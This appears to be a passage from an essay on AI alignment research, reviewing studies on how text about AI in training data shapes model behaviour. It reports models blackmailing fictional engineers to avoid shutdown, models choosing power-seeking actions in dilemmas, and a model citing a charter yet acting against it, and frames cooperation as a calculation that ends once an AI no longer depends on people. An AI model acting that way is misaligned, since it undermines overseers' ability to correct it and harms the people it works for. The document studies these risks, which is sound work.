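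There is some evidence that trained values can carry over to situations outside training. In work at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas they were trained on, and the improvements persisted when testers tried to provoke bad behavior.

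AI systems also depend on people today, which gives even an impatient AI a reason to cooperate. If an AI would stop working within a year without human technicians, then T in the preservation calculation is 1, and the AI does better by keeping the technicians at any discount factor above 0.0001. The same dependence can favor helpful systems that don't calculate, because developers withdraw products that harm their customers. But this dependence stops protecting people once the AI no longer needs them.

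### Forecasts as training text

Arguments about the far future could affect how AI systems behave even if they never persuade a model. Language models learn from what people write about AI, including predictions that it will seize power. A model that learns to associate AI characters with seizing power might act that way when it plays one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Anthropic thinks this has already happened. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires training otherwise similar models on different text.

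In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI in the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed most of this text from one model's data. To the data for two others, they added millions of invented articles, stories and lectures, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They asked the models to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The harmful action always offered something that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, a model designing its successor had to decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' values or to its own.

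The invented documents covered the situations in some of the questions but not in others:

| Training text | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would produce 50 percent, so the models trained on ordinary text or extra stories about bad AI showed no strong tendency toward harm. Good examples had a much larger effect. A model that had worked out why power is useful would have had little reason to change its behavior after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, so these small models were probably imitating their training text.

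After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read good examples. Even the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one with ordinary text, so these results give pessimists little reason to stop publishing warnings. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well as an agent, and the models were far smaller than today's leading systems.

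Researchers disagree about when such text has to appear in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents near the end of pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the documents. When the reflections appeared from the start, the model ranked truthfulness and justice highest and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding them only at the end had neither effect. The benefit shrank if post-training taught a different style of answer.

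Later training can easily override what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly. Then they showed it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

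Baines and colleagues then repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples to favor the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

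Other attempts have had mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical examples if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Baines and colleagues report that Kutasov's group at Anthropic improved agents' behavior this way and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. They also report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason at length.

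A single appeal to future AI, such as Turchin's message, is unlikely to have much effect as training text. Even when Tice and colleagues added documents only near the end of pretraining, they used about 500 million tokens, which is about as much text as 18,000 essays of 20,000 words each. Developers can also outweigh such text with a small number of their own examples.

Training on the message might even teach a model the wrong lesson, because the message portrays an AI that wants only paperclips and has to be talked out of killing people. Many of Tice and colleagues' good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. An author who hopes models will imitate mercy would probably do better to write many stories about merciful AIs than to bargain with a selfish one, though none of these experiments compared the two approaches.
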